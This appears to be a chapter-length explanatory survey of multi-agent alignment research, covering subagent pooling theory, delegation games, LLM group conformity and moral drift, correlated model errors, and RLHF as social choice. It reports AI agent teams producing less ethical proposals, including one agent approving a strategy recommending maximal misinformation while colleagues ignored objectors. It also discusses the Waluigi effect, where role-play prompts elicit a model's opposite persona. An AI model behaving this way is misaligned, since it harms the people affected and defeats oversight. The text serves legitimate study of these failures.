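A group can pass the prediction test even if its members would be better off without the group. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, propose a test based on the members' gains. They represent an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes. A high probability means both that the agent expects an outcome and that it tends to bring that outcome about, an idea they take from active inference, a theory of the brain. The agent's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability the agent assigns to that outcome. They chose this measure because developers train language models to maximize the log-probability of their training text.

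To combine agents, Lee and colleagues take a weighted sum of their utilities, as Harsanyi did, and turn the result back into probabilities. This gives the logarithmic pool that Dietrich also arrived at:

P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ / Z,

where the weights β add up to 1 and Z rescales the probabilities so that they do too. Member *i* gains from joining if its expected utility is higher when the pool determines the outcome than when it acts alone. The gain is

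Σ P(o) log Pᵢ(o) − Σ Pᵢ(o) log Pᵢ(o),

where both sums run over all the outcomes.

Suppose Alice and Bob both nearly always choose cake for dessert. When they don't, Alice usually has a tart and Bob usually has ice cream.

| | Cake | Tart | Ice cream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Bob | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Logarithmic pool, equal weights | 0.9375 | 0.03125 | 0.03125 |
| Ordinary average | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

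With equal weights, the logarithmic pool multiplies the square roots of Alice's and Bob's probabilities, which gives 0.9, 0.03 and 0.03. Dividing each by their sum, 0.96, gives the pool. Alice's expected utility is about −0.358 alone and −0.318 in the pool, so she gains 0.04 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and by symmetry so does Bob. Under the ordinary average (a *linear* pool), each of them loses about 0.09. The logarithmic pool does better because it makes an outcome rare if either member strongly dislikes it. In a linear pool, Alice gets Bob's ice cream about half as often as he would choose it.

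Lee and colleagues prove three general results.

- With only two outcomes, two agents with different distributions can't form a logarithmic pool in which one gains and the other doesn't lose.
- With three or more outcomes, there are groups of any size in which every member gains.
- With linear pooling, it is impossible for some members to gain and none to lose, however many outcomes there are.

The first result follows from a short formula. If an agent gives the first outcome probability xᵢ and the pool gives it x, the agent's gain is

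(x − xᵢ) log(xᵢ/(1 − xᵢ)).

The pool's probability always lies between those of the two agents. If they choose cake with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6, the equally weighted pool gives it a probability of about 0.79, so the second agent gains 0.08 and the first loses 0.25. If the agents favour different outcomes, both lose.

The construction for the second result resembles the dessert example. Every member strongly favours one shared outcome and has a private second choice that the others hardly ever pick. The pool makes all the private choices rarer and the shared outcome more common, and each member gains more from the shared outcome than it loses from its own second choice becoming rarer.

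Linear pooling fails because mixing different distributions makes the outcome less predictable. It amounts to picking a member at random and letting that member decide, so the random dictator does badly on both tests.

Some groups remain incompatible under logarithmic pooling. If three agents each put probability 0.98 on a different outcome and 0.01 on each of the other two, no positive weights let all of them gain. Lee and colleagues prove that such groups exist at every size.

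A member can also gain while its own parts lose. We can split Alice into two equally weighted subagents, one that chooses cake and tart equally often (0.497 each) and one that chooses cake 98% of the time. Their logarithmic pool is exactly Alice's distribution. When Alice joins Bob, she gains 0.04, but the first subagent loses about 0.12 and the second about 0.19, each measured by its own distribution. Lee and colleagues prove a general version, in which an agent gains and one of its subagents loses. So whether a coalition benefits all its members can depend on how finely we divide them.

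### Is log-probability a measure of welfare?

These gains are hard to interpret as benefits. Lee and colleagues show that a member's gain equals the entropy of its own distribution, minus the entropy of the pool, minus a nonnegative measure of how far the pool differs from the member. Entropy measures unpredictability, so a member can gain only if the pool is more predictable than the member's own distribution.

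Alice can gain more without Bob by squaring her own probabilities and rescaling them. She then chooses cake 99% of the time and gains about 0.23 nats, nearly six times her gain from the pool. If she wanted to maximise her expected log-probability, she would always choose cake. Choosing tarts 9% of the time would then look like a mistake, though she may just like some variety. The theory compares the pool with what Alice does now, not with the best she could do, so some of the benefit of joining a group may come only from being more decisive.

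The argument from training doesn't settle the matter either. Training scores a language model on text that other people wrote. If half of the sentences in the data end one way and half the other, the model scores best by giving each ending a probability of 0.5. In the theory, by contrast, the pool produces the outcomes, so an agent can raise its score by making the world more predictable. A weather forecaster who gives a storm a 90% chance scores well if it comes, but we wouldn't infer that the forecaster wants a storm.

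The theorem about two outcomes assumes that what an agent expects is also what it wants. Lee and colleagues also consider agents whose welfare is separate from their probabilities. Suppose Alice nearly always gets cake but would prefer a tart, and Bob nearly always gets a tart but would prefer cake. Pooling their probabilities equally gives each dessert a probability of one half, which makes both better off. The impossibility results therefore apply to agents whose expectations and wishes are the same, and it has not been shown that people or language models are like this.

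### Luigi and Waluigi

Lee and colleagues apply the theory to the *Waluigi effect*, named after the villainous counterpart of Nintendo's character Luigi. Some users have noticed that after developers train a language model to have a trait such as helpfulness, the opposite behaviour can become easier to elicit, often by asking the model to play a role.

In the theory, the language model is a logarithmic pool of personas, including a well-behaved one called Luigi. Another persona is *anti-aligned* with Luigi if, on the whole, it favours the outputs that Luigi avoids. Lee and colleagues show that if training raises Luigi's weight but hardly changes the model's overall behaviour, then either other personas that push in Luigi's direction must lose weight or anti-aligned ones must gain it, to cancel out the increase.

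For example, suppose Luigi has a weight of 0.2, Waluigi has 0.1, and a neutral persona that gives every output the same probability has 0.7. If Luigi and Waluigi would have equal and opposite effects at equal weight, the model's behaviour depends only on the difference between their weights. Raising Luigi to 0.3 and Waluigi to 0.2, and lowering the neutral persona to 0.5, therefore leaves the behaviour unchanged. But if a prompt then removed Luigi, Waluigi would have about 29% of the remaining weight, compared with 12.5% under the original weights.

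The theorem needs this third persona. In the simplest version that Lee and colleagues state, Waluigi is the only anti-aligned persona, no other persona may lose weight, and they conclude that Waluigi must gain weight. This is impossible because the weights add up to 1, so if Luigi gains weight, Waluigi has to lose it. The more general version avoids this contradiction because a neutral persona can lose weight while Luigi and Waluigi both gain.

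The theorem also depends heavily on the assumption that the behaviour hardly changes. Developers often limit how far fine-tuning can move a model, to preserve its abilities, but they train it to change its behaviour. If the limit leaves enough room, training can shift weight from Waluigi to Luigi. The theorem therefore describes one way the effect could arise, but doesn't show that training for good behaviour must produce it.

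A second theorem shows that, when the total change to the model is limited to a small amount, deliberately bringing out Waluigi and then suppressing it reduces the probability of bad outputs more than strengthening Luigi alone. Lee and colleagues offer this result as a theoretical baseline and don't claim that any particular model contains such personas. To use this method, a developer would first have to find Waluigi and then be sure of having removed it.

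### Are language models made of subagents?

Lee and colleagues' results show that any distribution that gives every outcome some probability can be written as the logarithmic pool of any number of different subagents, with weights we choose in advance. This means we can divide a language model into subagents in infinitely many ways. The fact that one of these divisions contains a Luigi and a Waluigi therefore isn't evidence that the model actually contains them.

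In *Hierarchical Agency*, Kulveit argues that the lack of a good mathematical theory of agents made of agents is a critical gap in AI alignment research. He wants a theory that describes the whole and its parts with the same kind of mathematical object, so that a company and its employees are both agents. It should also describe conflicts between levels, such as when a whole becomes more of an agent at the expense of its parts. Finally, it should represent goals and beliefs, including goals about other levels, such as a company's wish for more loyal employees.

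Kulveit compares the present situation to the time before game theory, when generals and gamblers understood a lot about conflict but had no common mathematics for it. Like Jørgensen and colleagues, he would call a group an agent when doing so helps predict its behaviour. He thinks of a language model as having one part that favours helpful answers and another that favours harmless ones, which interact as the model develops. He would like a theory that could distinguish a mind that suppresses some of its parts from one that treats them kindly.

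The two formal theories meet some of these requirements. Lee and colleagues use the same kind of object at every level, but their pools have no goals about their own members. Jørgensen and colleagues can represent conflicts between members, but they deliberately consider only behaviour. *Aligning what?*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of five to ten people work full time on this and related approaches.

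One critic replied to Kulveit that even the human mind is a poor example of an agent made of agents. The critic said this idea of the mind has been familiar since Minsky but is more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists. The critic also said that advanced AI systems will have separate components and conflicting tendencies, but that calling these agents won't help us understand them, and asked if the main question is just whether the agent at the top is aligned. Kulveit answered that the whole needn't be more powerful than its parts, and gave the example of a university's tea appreciation society, which is a rather weak agent made of students.

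Another reader agreed that we need to know when a system of agents is a single agent, and suggested a test. A choice shows intent if some combination of beliefs and goals makes it the only best choice. Suppose Alice and Bob can each show heads, show tails or toss a coin, and both toss. Each may have tossed because they expected the other to outguess any definite choice, so each individual choice shows intent. Their joint choice doesn't, because no single goal can make two coin tosses better than every definite result. By this test, Garrabrant's coalitions would stop being agents whenever fairness required them to toss a coin.

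Whether it is useful to describe a collection of agents as one agent may also depend on the purpose. *a phylogeny of agents* imagines a fully automated firm that we could describe as a market, a predictive system or a single utility maximiser, and argues that the same firm can be aligned under one description and misaligned under another.

We could apply the prediction test to a language model by strengthening the part that supposedly favours harmless answers, through training or a prompt, and checking whether describing the model as two subagents predicts the result better than describing it as one agent or none. Jørgensen and colleagues discuss language models only as a future application, and neither Kulveit nor his critics report such an experiment. The experiment would have to test a case where these descriptions make different predictions. If helpfulness and harmlessness always traded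 off at the same weights, a single agent that maximised their weighted sum would behave identically. Subagents can improve the predictions only if the weights shift with the situation, or if one part can veto what the other wants.

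## If every member is aligned, is the coalition aligned?

Developers mostly test AI systems one at a time, but aligned systems that each serve their own user well can still form a coalition that serves everybody badly. A coalition of misaligned systems can also serve people well.

Suppose Mira's robot and Jon's robot share a workshop. After each job, a robot can tidy up, or leave the mess and start on its owner's next task. Mira's utility comes first in each cell:

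| | Jon's robot tidies up | Jon's robot leaves the mess |
|---|---|---|
| Mira's robot tidies up | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Mira's robot leaves the mess | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each robot is perfectly aligned with its own owner, but the two are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both leave the mess, and the owners get 1 each when they could have had 3. If both robots cared enough about tidiness to accept a loss of 1 to their owners, each would be less aligned with its owner, but Mira and Jon would both be better off.

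Opposite errors can also cancel out. Suppose both owners want the workshop at 20°C, but one robot aims for 23°C and the other for 17°C, and the heating uses the average of their settings. The workshop is then at 20°C. If a technician corrects only the first robot, the temperature falls to 18.5°C.

### Delegation games

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) gives a general model of such cases. Each principal leaves all decisions to its own agent, and the agents' choices determine the outcome. Each agent and each principal assigns a utility to every outcome, and an agent's utilities may differ from its principal's.

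Their example has two self-driving cars that can take a motorway or a beach road. The motorway is worth 6 to a car and the beach road 2. If both take the same road, congestion lowers the value for each by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beach road. The motorway is therefore better for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3. If they took different roads, they would get 6 and 2, an average of 4. The ideal average would be 6, but they can't both have the motorway to themselves.

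Sourbut and colleagues distinguish problems of *control*, between a principal and an agent, from problems of *cooperation*, between the agents. Both kinds can come from what the agents want (alignment) or from how well they pursue it (capability).

| | Alignment | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The passenger wants a sea view, but the car prefers the motorway | The car miscalculates the best route |
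| Cooperation | Each car wants the motorway to itself | The cars can't plan or communicate well enough to avoid each other |

They measure each of the four on a scale from 0 to 1. *Individual alignment* compares an agent's utilities with its principal's. We first have to put both on the same scale. In their experiments, Sourbut and colleagues subtract the average over all outcomes from each utility, then divide by the length of the resulting list of numbers (the square root of the sum of their squares). If û and u are the rescaled lists for the principal and the agent, then

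individual alignment = 1 − ½ ‖û − u‖,

where ‖û − u‖ is the length of the difference between the lists. The result is 1 if the two have the same preferences and 0 if they have opposite ones. By this measure, the car has an alignment of 0.05 with a passenger who cares only about taking the beach road, and 0.69 with one who cares only about taking the motorway.

*Individual capability* measures how good an agent's choice is by its own utility function, given what the others do. It is 1 for the best possible reply and 0 for the worst, so a car that tosses a coin between the roads scores 0.5. *Collective alignment* measures how close each agent's preferences are to the group's, and gives more influence to agents with stronger preferences. It is 1 if all the agents want the same thing, and about 0.35 for the two cars. *Collective capability* measures how far the agents get from their worst equilibrium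 towards the best result they could achieve together. It is 0 if both cars take the motorway and 1 if they take different roads. Agents can raise it by signing binding contracts, as some trained agents learned to do.

### Why improving one component may not help

Even with perfect control, the owners can lose almost all of the available value. Suppose that in the workshop each owner gets 99 if both robots tidy up and 1 if neither does. If only one robot tidies up, its owner gets 0 and the other owner gets 100. Each robot still does best for its owner by leaving the mess, so each owner gets 1 instead of 99.

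Sourbut and colleagues prove that the loss can approach its maximum even as collective alignment approaches 1, meaning that the agents also want nearly the same thing. The traveller's dilemma shows how this can happen. Alice's and Bob's agents each name a whole number of dollars from 2 to 100. Both owners receive the lower number, but if the numbers differ, the owner whose agent named the lower one gets $2 more and the other gets $2 less. Alice and Bob both do well when both numbers are high, so their interests nearly coincide. But each agent gains by going $1 below the other, so the only equilibrium is for both to name 2.

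Even if the agents are perfectly aligned with their principals and cooperate perfectly, the result is only guaranteed to be Pareto optimal. The agents' total utility may weight the principals differently than the principals' own total does. If Alice's agent has the same preferences as Alice but its utilities are three times as large, agents that maximise their own total may choose what is best for her and leave Bob with nothing, as happened when we tripled her utilities in the earlier example of three projects.

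Sourbut and colleagues combine these problems in an upper limit on the principals' loss, which is the best average utility the principals could have had minus the average they get:

loss ≤ (4K/n) Σ m̂ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r[(w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − CC)(w* − w₀)] + R.

The first term concerns individual alignment, IAᵢ. There are *n* principals, m̂ᵢ is the strength of principal *i*'s preferences, and K depends on how we measure the length of a list of utilities. The second term concerns collective capability, CC. Here w* is the agents' best achievable average, w₀ is their average in the worst equilibrium, and w_ε is the corresponding average when they make mistakes. The factor *r* converts the agents' units into the principals'. R covers differences in these conversion rates and disappears if all the rates are equal or the agents all have the same preferences.

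If each passenger has the same utilities as their car, the first term and R are zero and *r* is 1. The cars make no individual mistakes but have no collective capability, so the limit is 4 − 3 = 1, which equals the passengers' average loss. A separate limit, based on collective alignment, applies to the gap between the ideal average and the best achievable one. For the cars, this limit is about 2.8, and the actual gap is 6 − 4 = 2.

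Both formulas only bound how bad the result can be, so lowering one term doesn't necessarily improve the result. Suppose both passengers care only about taking the motorway. When the cars fail to coordinate, both take the motorway and both passengers get what they want. If the cars learn to take different roads, the cars gain on average, but one passenger has to take the road by the sea. Better cooperation between agents helps people only if the agents' goals are close enough to those people's goals.

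To study typical cases, Sourbut and colleagues generated random games with about ten outcomes. They varied one measure at a time while holding the others at 0.9, and averaged the results over 25 games at each step. The principals did better as each measure rose, and alignment mattered more than capability, probably because coordination is easy in such small games. Low collective alignment capped the principals' welfare even when everything else was nearly perfect. The pattern held in games with up to 1,000 outcomes, though the theoretical limits became looser.

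In another test, with 100 random games, they estimated the four measures from a sample of outcomes. Alignment was much easier to estimate than capability, because capability depends on what an agent could have achieved, and we may never see those outcomes. We also have to see the agents act both alone and together, so we can't measure an AI system's collective capability by evaluating it by itself.

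### A score for a whole population

A delegation game requires a complete list of choices and utilities. Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, propose a simpler score for a population of people and machines. In each *problem area*, every member has a goal and a weight from 0 to 1 for how much the area matters to them. For a pair of members with weights w₁ and w₂, the score is

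c × √(w₁w₂),

where c is the probability that their goals are incompatible. We average this over all pairs, and then over the problem areas.

One of their case studies has a customer, a retailer and the retailer's recommender system. When the customer shops for household goods, the customer wants to avoid impulse purchases, the retailer wants to sell its stock, and the recommender's objective is to make the basket as expensive as possible.

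| Pair | Conflict | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer and retailer | 0.5 | 0.6 and 0.7 | 0.32 |
| Customer and recommender | 0.9 | 0.6 and 1 | 0.70 |
| Retailer and recommender | 0.3 | 0.7 and 1 | 0.25 |

The average is 0.42. For groceries it is only 0.09, because the customer wants convenience at a low price and the recommender helps by suggesting familiar items. The overall score is 0.26. So whether the recommender is aligned with the customer differs between groceries and clearance sales.

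The researchers chose the conflicts and weights in this example, so the numbers illustrate the method and don't measure a real shop. Averaging can also hide a serious conflict. In their other case study, a self-driving car meets a pedestrian, and the two can conflict in eight problem areas. If they conflict completely in all eight, the conflict score is 0.70 for avoiding a collision but only 0.21 overall, because most of the other areas matter little to the pedestrian.

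The score is closest to collective alignment in a delegation game, because it compares the members' goals with one another. It doesn't show whether they can cooperate or whether their goals are good for anyone else. A gang whose members all want to rob the same bank would score 0, the best possible result.

### Do groups of language models judge differently?

Researchers can compare a group of language-model agents with the same model working alone. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, gave six models moral dilemmas such as whether to push one person to their death to save five. Each model rated how acceptable the action was from 1 to 7, either alone or after six rounds of discussion with one or two copies of itself.

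The groups were more willing than single models to accept direct harm for a greater benefit. In personal dilemmas, where somebody has to harm a victim directly, the odds of a rating above any given level were about 1.8 times as high for models in groups as for models alone. The effect was strongest for Gemma 3, and for GPT-4.1 it was clear only in groups of three. Ratings did not change significantly in impersonal dilemmas, such as whether to divert a danger with a switch.

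Human groups shift in the same direction, apparently because they pay more attention to consequences. The cause in language models is less clear. Keshmirian and colleagues suggest that some groups become more impartial between strangers and people they know, but in their results for individual models, impartiality scores either fell or didn't change significantly. Five of the six models did become more willing to endorse harming somebody as a means to an end.

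Whether this makes the groups less aligned depends on whose values we use. A utilitarian might prefer the groups' answers, but a hospital that forbids its doctors to sacrifice one patient for others would not. Either way, the hospital couldn't test one of these models to learn what a group of them would recommend.

When the members are different models, the way they take turns can decide whose judgement prevails. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash decide who was to blame in 1,000 everyday disputes from Reddit, chosen because human commenters had disagreed most about them. When two models answered at the same time and then saw each other's answers, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in only 3.1% of disputes against Claude and 0.6% against Gemini, while Claude changed in 28.2% and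 Gemini in 41.2%. When the models spoke one after another, GPT-4.1 was much more likely to follow the others, and the order of speaking strongly affected the verdicts.

### Following the majority

A model may also go along with a group while its own leaning stays the same. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested nine models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions. They simulated groups of copies of one model, typically 50. At each step, one randomly chosen agent saw everybody's current opinion and stated its own. The probability that it chose opinion A closely followed the formula

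½(1 + tanh[β(m + h)]).

Here *m* is the share of the group that supports A minus the share that supports B, *h* is the model's own leaning towards A, and β is how strongly it conforms. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. Suppose β is 2 and *h* is 0.1. An agent picks A about 60% of the time in an evenly divided group, but only about 6% of the time if 90% of the group supports B. A group that starts with this majority can stay with B for a very long time even though every member leans towards A.

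Such a trap existed for more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with Gemini and 30% with ChatGPT. It didn't exist when the model's own leaning was strong enough. For example, groups of Gemma agents always came to favour renewable energy over fossil fuels, whatever majority they started with. On another question, the researchers took a group of 50 agents and added 35 that never changed their minds. When the researchers later removed those 35, the group kept the opinion that they had imposed.

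De Marzo and colleagues call an agent aligned if it follows its own default opinion, which isn't the same as having good values. A model with a bad default might do better by following the majority. In their study, groups that started evenly divided moved towards the default, so the main danger is that somebody could push a group into a bad position and then leave.

Agents' choices can also shift when they only want to match one another. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) simulated a game in which random pairs of agents earn points by choosing the same word from two options. They tested four models on 11 word pairs, running 1,000 simulations of 24 agents for each combination, with choice probabilities taken from the models. Depending on the combination, groups exaggerated the model's initial preference, reversed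 it, or developed a preference the model didn't have. Llama 3.1, for example, slightly preferred "straight" to "gay" when alone, but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

Larger groups were more predictable, and above a certain size they always settled on the same word. This size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A test with a few agents may therefore give mixed results even when a large deployment would always settle on the same word.

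### When nobody considers the whole problem

In the experiments so far, every agent saw the same question. Companies more often divide a task between agents. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) compared single agents with teams of the same model on 12 tasks. Ten of the tasks were to write business proposals, such as a plan to raise a bank's profits, and were based on cases in which US regulators had accused companies of breaking the law. The other two were to write software. The researchers scored the results for business value and ethics. They based the ethics score for the proposals on the published constitution that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models.

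With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams achieved better business results, but their proposals scored 2.92 points lower on ethics than single agents' proposals, on a scale from 1 to 7. Part of this gap arose because single agents refused the task more often, and refusals earned a perfect ethics score. Without refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. Human raters who judged 74 proposals also found the teams' proposals less ethical, giving them an average of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.72 for single agents' proposals.

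The transcripts suggest that the teams lost track of concerns that the model could raise when working alone. A single agent saw the whole problem and considered the ethics. In a team, an agent that only had to search the web or project revenues usually didn't. Some agents with broader roles did object, but the others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. Having a reviewer also doesn't help much if the reviewer assumes that another agent is responsible for ethics. In one software task, an agent asked a colleague to approve a strategy that recommended as much misinformation as possible, and the colleague approved it even though it had written a more balanced algorithm itself.

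A better model sometimes solved the problem. With Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap between single agents and teams, on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly disappeared for the proposals (from 0.48 to 0.05) and for software that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis (from 0.15 to 0.01). For software that recommended news, single agents and teams both improved by about 0.21, so the gap between them stayed at 0.14. With GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, there was a gap in only some of the tasks. So the loss doesn't always happen, but a good score for a single agent doesn't show that a team will avoid it.

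Adding more aligned members doesn't always help. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) reports 1,584 simulations of groups of agents in 16 languages. In English, groups behaved better when a larger share of the agents were told to be safe. In Japanese, the same change made groups of Llama agents behave worse, though the other two models tested didn't show this reversal.

Großmann points out that De Marzo's and Shen's experiments use different notions of alignment, and that neither established that the members were perfectly aligned before they interacted. The experiments therefore show that a group can do worse than its members by the standard each research team chose, but the claim that perfectly aligned members can still fail together rests on examples like the workshop. A group can fail in either way without being an agent with a goal of its own. The test by Jørgensen and colleagues is meant to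 detect whether a group is such an agent.

### When members make the same mistakes

A group can also fail because its members were wrong in the same way from the start, even if their values don't change and their communication doesn't break down. If both robots in the workshop mistakenly aim for 23°C, averaging their settings still gives 23°C. People ask several systems in the hope that their errors will differ. If 15 models each answered a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time and made independent errors, a majority vote would be right 99.6% of the time.

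Real models' errors are far from independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The correlation for human forecasters is usually 0.1 to 0.3. Averaging the forecasts of three equally accurate forecasters cuts the variance of the error by about 53% if their errors have a correlation of 0.2, but by only about 15% if the correlation is 0.77.

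Voting can even do worse than relying on one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, but majority voting provides no way to identify which one.

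Choosing members from different companies may help less than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that some models with no publicly known connection gave the same answer on nearly every question that both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to make more similar mistakes, so the members of a coalition made up of only the most accurate models may be unable to correct one another.

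## Can a joint objective track human values?

A coalition can carry out its joint objective perfectly and still serve people badly if the objective has little to do with what they value. A thermometer tracks the temperature because its reading would change if the room got warmer or colder. A broken one stuck at 20°C is right only when the room happens to be at 20°C. Similarly, a joint objective tracks people's values only if different values would have produced a different objective. It also has to adjust as people learn and change their minds, and take into account everyone whose values matter.

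If somebody knows every member's true utility function, Harsanyi's weighted sum depends on all of them. Developers don't know these functions and have to infer them from what people say and do, as they already do on a large scale when they train language models.

### How training already combines preferences

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to fit a *reward model*, which scores answers so that the one people picked usually scores higher. They then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. Because the reward model combines many people's choices into one score for each answer, it is a joint objective, even if nobody chose how much weight each person gets.

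Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a company that trains an assistant to help students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college in the United States. Suppose the assistant can either explain the grant or give tips on writing an essay, with these utilities on a common scale:

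| | Grant information | Essay tips |
|---|---|---|
| High-income students (80%) | 0 | 1 |
| Low-income students (20%) | 10 | 0 |
| Average utility | 2 | 0.8 |
| Comparisons won | 20% | 80% |

The grant information does more good on average, but the reward model gives the essay tips a higher score because they win four comparisons out of five. Collecting more comparisons wouldn't help. If the grant information were worth only 2 to low-income students, its average utility would be 0.4 and the essay tips would be the better choice, but each student would still pick the same answer as before. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from pooled comparisons.

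Training can then exaggerate the majority's preference. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), ideal training multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(kr), where r is the answer's score and k is the strength of the training, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. In the example, the essay tips score ln 4 more than the grant information. If the original model gave each answer half the time, the trained model mentions the grant 20% of the time when k is 1, 6% when k is 2 and 1.5% when k is 3.

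With more than two answers and unlimited data, a reward model that can give any answer any score ranks each answer by the average share of comparisons it wins against the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this is a voting rule called the *Borda count*. Suppose 60% of users prefer answer A to answer B. We then add C, a slightly worse copy of B, which everyone ranks just below B.

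| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B now has the highest score, although most users still prefer A to B. Language models often produce several versions of the same answer, so the scores can depend on how many versions are in the data. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but somebody has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as close.

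The Borda count also tends to favour answers that few people dislike. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests this may be one reason models can sound like a "safe average", even when they aren't trained to be cautious.

A single score also hides disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a method that estimates a range of scores for each answer. They used data from Anthropic in which some people had picked the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of judgement preferred the harmful answer for 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. The best version of their method preferred it for 13% when each answer was scored by the bottom of its range, and was only two percentage points less accurate at recognising helpful answers. This rule is cautious because an answer that some people strongly dislike gets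 a low score. That would help if the objectors have noticed a real danger, but it also gives a lot of influence to whoever has the most extreme views.

### How much average utility can this lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss by a method's *distortion*. This is the highest average utility that any policy could achieve, divided by the average utility that the method achieves, in the worst case. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that a user picks answer x over answer y with probability

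1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y)))),

where β measures how reliably people choose what they prefer. If β is 5, someone who values x at 1 and y at 0 picks x 99.3% of the time. If the difference is only 0.1, they pick x 62% of the time. Choices therefore contain some information about how strongly people feel, but pooling them can destroy it.

Suppose 20% of users value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 80% value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. When β is 5, the special answer wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, since 0.2 × 0.993 + 0.8 × 0.378 ≈ 0.5. The others also win half of theirs, so the pooled data can't be used to tell which answer is special. But the special answer has an average utility of 0.2, and the others have 0.08. If there are many answers and each user makes only one comparison, no method can do much better than guessing,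 so it will usually pick an answer with 2.5 times less average utility than the special one.

By adjusting the proportions slightly, Gölz and colleagues prove that every method has a distortion of at least

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is about 2.53 when β is 5. Ordinary training from human feedback can do worse. For large β its distortion is at least about β, roughly twice the minimum. It can even grow exponentially with β if developers limit how far training may move the model from its starting point, as they usually do. The reward model fits the most common comparisons best, so it can rank two rarely compared answers in the wrong order. If the limit keeps the model away from the popular answers, it has to choose between those two.

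*Nash learning from human feedback* reaches the minimum distortion. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in a vote, without using scores. In the example with the copied answer, it always chooses A, because A beats both B and C. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, it mixes all three.

These are worst cases, and the typical loss may be much smaller. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) tested the methods on people's ratings of four coffees. Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28 for the group it served worst. Their method, which can serve different coffees to different people, reduced this to 1.08. They prove that a single policy can achieve the best possible worst-case bound for every group on a list, even if the groups overlap. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite,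 the group's distortion can approach 1.

The method needs the list of groups in advance, and it needs more data to serve a small group well. It also works only if people can receive different things. A robot can make Mira and Jon different coffees, but it can't satisfy both if one wants the fence mended and the other wants it left broken.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

In 1951, Kenneth Arrow showed that no voting rule for turning people's rankings of three or more options into a group ranking can meet all four conditions he set.

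- The procedure works whatever rankings people have.
- The group's ranking is complete and transitive.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B.
- The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how each person ranks A against B.

Arrow proved that only a dictatorship meets all four conditions. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) uses an example of 23 voters to show how much the choice of rule can matter.

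| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

C wins under the Borda count. A wins under instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first choices and transfers its votes. B wins under ranked pairs. One majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. Ranked pairs ignores the narrowest of these majorities, the one for A over B.

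Arrow's theorem is about rankings, so it doesn't rule out a weighted sum of utilities on a common scale. Such a sum ranks every pair of options consistently, respects unanimity and has no dictator if several weights are positive. Its ranking of A and B depends only on people's utilities for A and B. But Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that the impossibility remains even if we know each person's utility function, as long as we can't compare utilities between people. Rescaling everyone's utilities from 0 to 1 avoids the theorem by giving up the fourth condition, which is why adding an unwanted fourth project could change the winner among the first three.

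Designers must therefore choose between comparing people's gains and letting other options affect the result. Arrow thought that comparisons between people had no meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* reports Sen's view that using rankings alone is easier to defend for voting than for judging welfare. If we want to know whether the Pell Grant information does more good than the essay tips, the most important fact is how the students' gains compare.

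### Choosing the rule on purpose

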